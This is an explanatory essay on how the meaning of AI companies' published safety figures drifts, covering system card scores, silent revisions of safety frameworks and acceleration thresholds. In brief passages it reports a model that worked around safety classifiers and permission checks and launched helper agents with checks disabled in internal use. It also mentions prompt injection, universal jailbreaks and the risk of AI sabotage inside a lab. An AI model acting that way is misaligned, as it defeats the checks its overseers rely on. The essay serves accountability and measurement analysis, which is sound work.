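# Preventing definitional drift in the safety figures that AI companies disclose

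## What a safety figure is made of and how its meaning can change

AI companies publish numbers about how safe their models are and how people use them. One might be the share of harmful requests that a model declines to help with, and another might be the share of users who show signs of distress. The company usually also decides what counts as harm or distress, chooses the test and runs it. A better number can therefore mean that the model is safer or that the company now counts something else. Definitional drift is a change in what a published figure counts or means while its name stays the same, whether or not anyone intended the change.

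### The figures and where they appear

Many of these figures appear in system cards, the documents that developers release with new models to describe the tests they ran and the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. One of its main figures is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful test prompts to which the model replied without facilitating the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% through the API, which programmers use to build the model into their own products, and 99.53% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where Anthropic adds standing instructions called a system prompt.

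The same card has an incident figure. Anthropic monitors use of the model inside the company, and found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs) the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks disabled. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track a related count of "AI subversion incidents", but adds that no single metric captures the whole picture.

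Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test for severe harm and what they do when a model reaches a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer commits to act. Anthropic's framework has one called CB-1, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one called CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Some thresholds look more like measurements. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the company's pace of development. Developers also publish risk reports, which assess the risks their models pose at a given date. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate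 of the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low".

Companies also put figures on web pages written for the public. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) gives attack success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 83.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, and 7.1% for its successor, Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the best-known distress figures. It reports that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one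 million users in mental distress* put the total at 1.2 million people. Companies that sell shares to the public also report user numbers and revenue in securities filings. Definitions matter as much there, as two very different figures for OpenAI's revenue showed in autumn 2026.

### The parts of a figure

Six choices determine what a safety figure means: the event it counts, the unit, the population, the time window, the measuring instrument and the method of aggregation.

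Readers can easily miss a difference in the event being counted, as OpenAI's post shows. The post gives two figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covers "explicit" indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure covers a broader event, "explicit or implicit" indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Because the figures differ in both event and unit, nobody can calculate one from the other.

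The unit alone can change a figure more than tenfold. In a hypothetical week, 200,000 users hold 1,000,000 conversations containing 10,000,000 messages. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags 1,500 messages as showing distress, and these come from 500 conversations and 400 users. The rate of distress is 0.2% of users, 0.05% of conversations or 0.015% of messages. All three are correct, but a company that switched from users to messages would publish a number about thirteen times smaller. If the users who are not in distress started writing twice as much, the message rate would roughly halve while the user rate stayed the same. The LessWrong essay *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a real example, in which one of Fable 5's safeguards triggered in 0.03% of queries but in 0.1% of organizations.

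The population is the set of users, prompts or products that the figure covers, and the time window is the period it covers. OpenAI counts people active in a given week. Over a month, the detector would have about four times as many chances to flag each person, so a monthly share would probably be higher, though not four times higher, because many of the same people would be flagged in more than one week.

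The measuring instrument is the classifier, grading model, test set or guide for human raters that turns raw records into counts. OpenAI compares its own measurement difficulty to screening for a rare disease. As a hypothetical example, suppose one person in 10,000 is ill, and a test catches 99% of the ill but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it flags 99 who are ill and 9,999 who are not. If the share flagged were published as the rate of illness, it would be about 1.01%, roughly a hundred times the true rate. Halving the false alarms would lower the published rate to about 0.51%, even though the number of ill people stayed the same.

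Aggregation is the rule that combines many results into one number. Anthropic gives its prompt injection results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts about 7.2% of the time, and either number could be called the "attack success rate". Averaging across settings can also hide large differences. The 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 combines 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic's comparison includes no screen tasks for three models from other developers (Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3), so any overall rate for them leaves out the setting in which Haiku 5.5 did worst.

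### How the meaning changes

The most obvious way to change a safety figure's meaning is to reword its definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's framework since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. After such an edit, "threshold not reached" refers to a different threshold. Silent revisions, which are material changes that the developer's own account does not identify, are harder to catch, and one study has looked for them in safety frameworks.

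A definition can also keep its wording while the people applying it interpret it differently. Anthropic runs multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user steers the model toward harm over a whole conversation, and reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. That definition is the same in its June and September 2026 cards. But for one topic, influence operations, the September grading criteria count partial assistance as harmful even when the model doesn't complete the request, so "appropriately" now means something stricter. Outside testers ran into a similar ambiguity with Fable 5, which passes some questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

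Changing how a figure is measured can change the figure even when its definition stays the same. Anthropic has an automated test of how well its safeguards resist an attacker seeking help with cyberattacks. For Fable 5.1, the company moved the program that detects cheating in this test to a newer model, removed two tasks and added seven. It then reran the test on three older models, which keeps the comparison fair. Sometimes the effect is trivial. Anthropic revised one score in its Opus 4.6 card from 83.97% to 83.73% after improving a detector, according to the card's changelog.

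A figure's meaning also changes when the population it covers changes. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives an "overall harmless response rate" from tests in English only, after the company had added policy areas and refreshed some prompts. The September 2026 figure has the same name but covers seven languages.

A company may also replace a metric with a similar one. In the September card, Anthropic replaced its test suite for influence operations with a new one that has sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations each, and includes less overt work such as debugging code or classifying posts for a manipulation campaign. Anthropic explains the switch, but a reader who compares only the scores from before and after it could miss that they come from different tests.

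Lastly, a company can stop publishing a figure. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its refusal figures down by language. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.21% of benign requests in English and 0.94% in Hindi, against 0.41% overall. The September card gives only the overall figures and does not mention the missing breakdown. An earlier card may have announced the change. Either way, readers of the September card can't tell whether Hindi speakers still get more refusals.

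### One model, two scores

These changes often happen together, and an outsider sees only their combined effect. This effect is unusually easy to see in Anthropic's cards, because each new card scores some older models again. The table compares each model's first published score with a later one.

| Model and figure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, suicide and self-harm, multi-turn | 98% | 74% (API), 82% (claude.ai) |
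| Sonnet 4.6, harmless response rate | over 99% | 97.71% (API) |
| Mythos Preview, harmless response rate | 97.84% | 95.86% (API) |
| Opus 4.8, harmless response rate, API | 97.98% | 97.46% |
| Opus 4.8, harmless response rate, claude.ai | 99.17% | 98.79% |
| Fable 5, harmless response rate, API | 96.94% | 96.94% |
| Fable 5, harmless response rate, claude.ai | 98.51% | 99.54% |

The later scores come from Anthropic's June 2026 card, except for Fable 5, whose June score is the earlier one and whose later score is from September. The earlier scores for Opus 4.8 appear in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, and those for Mythos Preview appear in *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card.

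The most striking change is in the suicide and self-harm row, where Sonnet 4.6's multi-turn score fell from 98% to 74%. The margins of error, 4 points in February and 9 in June, are far too small to explain this. A reader who compared Fable 5's June score on the API (58%) with Sonnet 4.6's February score would see a 40-point drop, but 24 of those points come from scoring Sonnet 4.6 again. Anthropic's only explanation is "routine evaluation updates". Between the February and June cards, it added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm, and merged two child safety categories (*Section 8*). The new substances category may well have lowered the overall harmless rate, since Anthropic names that area as a weakness of its recent models, but it cannot explain the suicide and self-harm result. The split probably doesn't explain it either,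 because Sonnet 4.6's single-turn score in that area, from prompts with one reply each, barely moved (99.73% to 99.65%). The cause of the multi-turn fall remains unknown.

Fable 5's failure rate on claude.ai moved the other way, falling from 1.49% to 0.46%, while its API score did not change. Anthropic may have rerun the claude.ai version with a better system prompt, in which case users do get safer answers. But "routine evaluation updates" could also mean that it graded the answers differently, in which case they are no safer.

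Many of these examples come from Anthropic partly because it publishes so much. A change in definition can only break a series of figures if the company publishes one. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared eight developers' disclosures on dangerous-capability tests in late 2025, it found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba for the models it examined.

### Drift, real change and error

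A figure can change for three reasons, and anyone who holds the raw records can tell them apart. If the old and new methods give different results on the same records, the method has changed. If one method gives different results on old and new records, something in the world has changed, whether the model's behavior, the users' behavior or the mix of users. If the same method gives two results on the same records, somebody has made a mistake, and the figure needs a correction, like the one for a reporting error that Anthropic logged in the changelog of its Opus 4.5 card.

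In the invented week, 400 users were flagged, or 0.2%. The company then adopts a new classifier, which would have flagged only 300 users that week. The next week, with the same number of users, it flags 330. Measured by the new classifier in both weeks, distress rose by a tenth, but the published rate appears to improve by nearly a fifth, from 0.2% to 0.165%, because the first week's figure came from the old classifier.

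Counts of blocked requests are especially prone to changes in meaning, because the safeguard that blocks the requests also determines the count. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. A chart of blocked biology requests would show a steep drop from that week on, even if users kept making the same requests.

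### Honest reasons and bad incentives

These changes can happen without bad faith. Developers have to replace tests that every model passes, and they encounter new kinds of misuse that do not fit older categories. The concepts being measured are also imprecise. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so even small clarifications to the rating guide will change some verdicts. OpenAI warns in the same post that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

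Manipulation is also a poor explanation for the Anthropic record. Most of the later scores are worse than the first ones. A company trying to flatter its new model would have wanted it to score better than the older ones, but in the June card both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still beat the new Fable 5 on the API after rescoring.

Developers still have an incentive to choose definitions that produce favorable figures. A low harm rate helps to sell a product and reassure regulators, while reaching a threshold can oblige the developer to add costly safeguards. The people who choose the definition work for the developer, and they can often see how each option would change the figure before they choose. Companies also increasingly use their own models to do the measuring. The commentator thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude.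 Figures can become biased without anyone falsifying them if staff look harder for faults in the classifier after a bad month than after a good one. If three defensible revisions in a row each lower a reported harm rate by 10%, the rate ends up 27% lower with no change in the model.

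## Finding out whether a company has changed its definitions

Outsiders rarely have a company's raw records, but they can compare successive versions of its published safety framework. Developers usually describe what each revision changed, and anyone can check that description against the texts. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and warned that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a weakened commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much companies leave out when they describe their revisions.

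### Comparing two versions

The first step is to save every version, because companies replace and withdraw files. Zhu collected all the public versions of the frameworks that twelve developers published around the AI Seoul Summit of 2024 and afterwards. For each of the 43 files, Zhu recorded a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters computed from the file's contents. Adding one comma to a file produces a different hash, so a reader who downloads a framework again later can compare hashes to tell whether the company has replaced the file. A new hash doesn't prove that the wording changed. Microsoft, for example, once replaced a file to repair garbled text.

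Saving files early matters because companies may stop offering old versions. Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog describes four versions. When Zhu looked for the first three, Anthropic's portal no longer offered them, so readers could not check the changelog against the earlier text.

Next, the reader matches each commitment in the older version to the passage in the newer one that governs the same thing, even if the company has moved or renumbered it. Zhu defines a commitment as any statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". The company may have kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Commitments that appear only in the newer version are additions. Seven of the twelve developers had revised their frameworks, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions.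 Zhu traced twelve of these pairs, producing 710 coded rows.

Most edits to a policy document are trivial, so the reader then has to decide which ones are material. Zhu's test is whether the edit alters at least one of six dimensions of a commitment:

- its scope
- the threshold or trigger that activates it
- the actor who carries it out, including any outside party
- the strength of the obligation
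- what the company will disclose, and to whom
- the consequence that follows from a result

Replacing "will" with "may" is a material change because it weakens the obligation, while correcting a cross-reference is not. Whether a change to a list is material depends on how the list is introduced. If a company promises tests "including" four kinds, dropping one is material, but items after "for example" only illustrate the promise, so the company can swap them freely.

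Lastly, the reader compares each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Meta changed its response to a "high" risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and described the change in those words in its changelog, so Zhu coded it as announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it disclosed "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction, so the change is partially announced. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the change is silent because it does not appear in any of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog.

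A company's published accounts of the same revision can differ. Anthropic (2026) keeps a version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website. The entry for version 2.1, from March 2025, describes "minor updates" and lists new thresholds. It omits a change recorded in the changelog inside the policy, which says Anthropic had "decided not to maintain a commitment" to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The commitment became controversial two months later, when Anthropic released its first model under the protections it calls ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

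### How much change goes unannounced

Zhu sums up each revision in a silent revision rate. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate counts a partially announced change as unannounced, and the lenient rate counts it as announced. For OpenAI's revision of April 2025, for example, Zhu traced 41 commitments from the old version. OpenAI weakened or removed 30 of them, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added ten commitments, so M is 30 + 2 + 10 = 42. In its changelog, OpenAI announced 18 of these changes, partially announced 14 and omitted 10. The strict rate is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%.

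| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
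| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Across the eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. A long explanation can still be incomplete. In more than 14,000 words explaining version 3.0, Anthropic announced 28 of 86 changes. The changes it never identified there include the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Explanations with more separate items tended to omit less, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

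The table leaves out xAI, which revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. Zhu found 88 material changes in those revisions but did not calculate a rate for them, because there was no account to compare them with. A company that explains nothing therefore does not worsen the overall figure. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

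Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu counts across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. (The rows of Zhu's table add up to 307, but the share is the same.) The share is this high partly because Zhu codes a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. Without the 54 such cases, it is 70%.

Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed.

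The rate of silent changes did not fall after January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to publish a justification for material modifications. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date (92 of 153 changes) and 67% for the five after it (160 of 239). Across all twelve pairs, the share of weakenings went from 78% to 72%. These figures are weak evidence about the law's effect, because Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group and the two companies with revisions on both sides moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

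### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Changes to thresholds matter most for interpreting a safety figure. Zhu found that these changes repeatedly remove a number. For example, Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached that threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, dropped the 2x and replaced the dates with "historical rates", although DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

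Suppose AI progress is now running at twice its 2020–2024 pace but only 1.3 times its 2025 pace. Under the old wording, DeepMind would have trouble denying that the acceleration was substantial. Under the new wording, the answer depends on which past period the company picks as its baseline. The revision also cut "can or", so a model that could cause the acceleration no longer counts until someone has used it that way. Zhu coded the change as a partially announced weakening. Under the study's own rule on lists, removing "e.g. 2x" might not have been material by itself, because "e.g." introduces an illustration, but there is a stronger case that removing the dates and "can" was material.

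xAI's framework had a number too. In August 2025 the company set a limit on dishonesty: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The wording had stayed the same while the population it covered had shrunk. Then, in June 2026, xAI replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk and, as Zhu found, published no account of the change.

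Companies sometimes edit a document without changing its version label. Nine of Zhu's 43 files replaced an earlier file that had the same label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname, but Meta's replacement of version 1.1 in March 2025 contained two material changes. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the framework's scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only match the capabilities of the best existing ones. It also changed what triggers a decision not to release a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". A citation of "version 1.1" could refer to either text, so careful readers also cite the hash or the download date.

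### How far to trust the silent revision rate

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The later checks also used Claude models, so Anthropic's models helped judge Anthropic's own disclosures. Zhu also wrote the codebook, settled the disputed rows and had a hypothesis about the answer. Other people can repeat the exercise because the coding sheet and instructions are public, but so far the checks mainly show that several models apply Zhu's rules in much the same way.

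In a sample of fifty rows, two further Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but much less on whether it was announced, partially announced or silent. Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on the first question but only 0.59 and 0.60 on the second, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements on the second question were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Using the new coders' verdicts would lower the strict rate in that sample from 58% to 52% or 55%.

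The lenient rate is less stable than that comparison suggests. It was 53% in an earlier round of coding and fell to 30% after Zhu re-examined every disputed row under stricter guidance on how specific a changelog line must be to count as a mention. This moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Zhu publishes the headline rates under both sets of codes, so readers can see how much of the fall came from the coding.

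Both rates also depend on how the coder divides the document into commitments. A promise to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks could be one commitment or three, so a company that drops it without notice could be recorded as making one silent change or three. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document and counted a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

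The finding that companies are more often silent about weakening commitments than about strengthening them rests on few revisions. Zhu's significance test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share a changelog and probably the same authors. Counted by revision, weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight. Eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Some of those revisions are also weak evidence on their own. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and in Anthropic's move to version 3.0 the two rates were 77% and 75%.

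Even a well-established gap would not show that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organizations. In one, the staff who write a changelog record the changes they intended and don't notice the others, so they would omit loosened and tightened definitions alike. In the other, organizations show outsiders a reassuring structure and talk less about what they loosen. The results fit the second explanation better, but Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and notes that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. There is also no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high.

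A redline avoids most of these problems because it marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, and Zhu gave all five a rate of zero without tracing them. As a test, Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries did not disclose two of them on the strict reading. Readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter. Zhu wants the law to require companies to list each material change and its direction.

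### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 change

One of the best-known disputes about a changed definition concerns a revision that Anthropic made openly. Its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until May 2025, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" in a policy footnote that excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, it rewrote the footnote, promising controls against "basic insider risk" and excluding both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the people the standard protects against, so a reader who compared only the main text would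 have missed the change.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Critics objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Nobody outside knew how many employees could request access, and an outside hacker who took over one of their accounts might be able to use it to reach the weights. The timing also led to suspicion that Anthropic's security had not met the old wording. Others replied that a company learns more about a risk as the risk gets closer, and may reasonably decide that a weaker requirement is enough. The critics answered that the public can't respond to a change made a week before it takes effect in practice.

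Anthropic's explanation is in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat behind the standard involves many people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic considers more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. Anthropic thinks too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. For the research-automation threshold, the main worry is sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which doesn't require stolen weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also describes the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution, because Anthropic had not determined that the model needed it. That defense is weaker than it sounds, because the policy requires Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold whenever it can't show otherwise.

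This explanation gives a reason why the narrower scope might be adequate, but it doesn't explain why the change came that week or give the number of employees excluded, so the suspicion about compliance has been neither proven nor answered. On Zhu's scale the revision counts as fully visible, because Anthropic published a redline, and both the changelog and the website gave the direction of the change. The disagreement is over the website's description of it as a "minor revision". An outsider who keeps a log of definitions should therefore record when each change took effect and which decisions the company made under it soon afterwards.

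### What comparing frameworks leaves out

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, keeps a running log called the Watchtower, which according to Gallagher tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It covers material that a study of frameworks would skip. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that in 2025 the group noticed Anthropic had deleted several commitments made with the Biden administration from its transparency hub, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks. Such a log can't be used to calculate a rate, because it records only the edits that somebody noticed and thought worth writing up, without counting all the changes made.

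Comparing texts also fails when a company reads the same words differently. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity capability, which appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, the risk of a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators did not find the wording ambiguous. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this dispute, because the text had not changed.

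The largest gap is that Zhu measured commitments and thresholds, not the rates that companies report. The study deliberately excludes system cards, so it would not capture the 24-point fall in Sonnet 4.6's score on suicide and self-harm. Nobody has yet published a comparable silent revision rate for reported figures.

An outsider can still adapt the procedure by saving each system card and web page, matching figures that share a name, and recording the event, unit, population, time window, instrument and method of aggregation for each. If a new document describes any of these differently, or stops describing it, the outsider checks whether the developer mentioned the change. Older models that reappear in a new card, as Sonnet 4.6 did, are especially useful because their old and new scores can be compared. If the developer has not rescored any older models, the outsider can compare only the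 descriptions, which may stay the same even after the developer retrains a classifier.

Outside tests can catch some of those cases. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that uses a dataset of more than 400 social issues to track what models refuse to discuss over time. The researchers ran it on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek, and found that it could detect unannounced policy changes. The same approach could help check published refusal rates. If a developer reports a sharp fall in refusals but outsiders get the same result as before on a fixed set of prompts, the developer may have changed its test or the way it counts. But outsiders can only test behavior that they can provoke themselves. The share of users in distress and the number of incidents inside a company come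 from private records, so outsiders cannot see a change of classifier behind those figures unless the company discloses it or gives someone access.

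## Judging a claim that a threshold has not been reached

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which depends on the pace of progress doubling. Days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had concluded that the company might already have crossed the threshold in July. Much of the disagreement arises because the threshold's wording doesn't specify what has to double or how sure anyone has to be that it has.

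Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under its policy, a model that has crossed counts as "highly capable", and if the company heavily redacts the public version of a risk report on that model, it must get an outside review of the report. It also plans to strengthen security and log its internal AI development much more closely at that point.

### How the wording changed

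Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It applied to AI systems that can "significantly advance AI development". In March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic split it into two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up what the company calls "effective scaling". Effective scaling combines growth in computing power with improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.

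Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, as version 3.0, and then changed this threshold twice in five months. It called the changes in version 3.1, from 2 April, "mostly clarificatory", although it acknowledged in the same changelog entry that some of the changes to the threshold were substantive. The second change took effect on 8 July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Dramatic acceleration has two conditions:

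- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares that rate both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

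Anthropic explained the July change with a hypothetical case raised in discussion, in which progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI tools prevented the slowdown. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because AI might continue to do no more than offset the slowdown. The company wants the threshold to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems at an increasing pace, but it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

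The reasoning is sound, but the change made the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it a week before the date its next risk report would cover. The change probably did not affect the verdict in August, because nobody was arguing that progress at Anthropic had slowed down.

### What a factor of 2 can measure

A company can double its staff's output, the speed of its research or the rate at which its models' capabilities grow. These are different achievements, and the last is by far the hardest.

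Staff output had more than doubled well before August. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A LessWrong discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa gives one reason the figure could overstate the gain. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects. The rest of an eightfold rise in code output would have to come from more code per project or more projects that are never finished.

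*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports even higher estimates from Anthropic employees, who said in informal Slack polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Research speed is the rate at which those employees find better ways to build models. It rises more slowly than their output, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power. Capabilities rise even more slowly, because they depend on the computing power used for training as well as on better methods.

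Anthropic gives an example in a footnote to the policy. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27 times. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so research has to go three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast.

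Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relates staff output to research speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. In a simple model where labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the desired research speedup. The table combines this rule with Anthropic's example.

| Speed-up in staff output | Speed-up in research | Speed-up in capability growth |
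|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |

So a company whose staff work twice as fast may be improving its models only 20% faster. The rule also gives a minimum, because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra guesses that a doubling at Anthropic now requires a labor speed-up of about 10 times. That is close to the result of the Slack polls, but the assumptions and the polls are both too rough for the match to mean much.

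### The August report and METR's reading of it

METR (2026) had already criticized how Anthropic handled this risk in its previous report, from February. It objected that the company's argument left out substantial acceleration short of full automation. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarizing a staff survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after that report.

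The August report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The report appeared in mid-August but describes the models as of 15 July. The policy had allowed such a gap, of up to 30 days, only since its July revision. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's summary of the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic concluded that it had not reached that point, though it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

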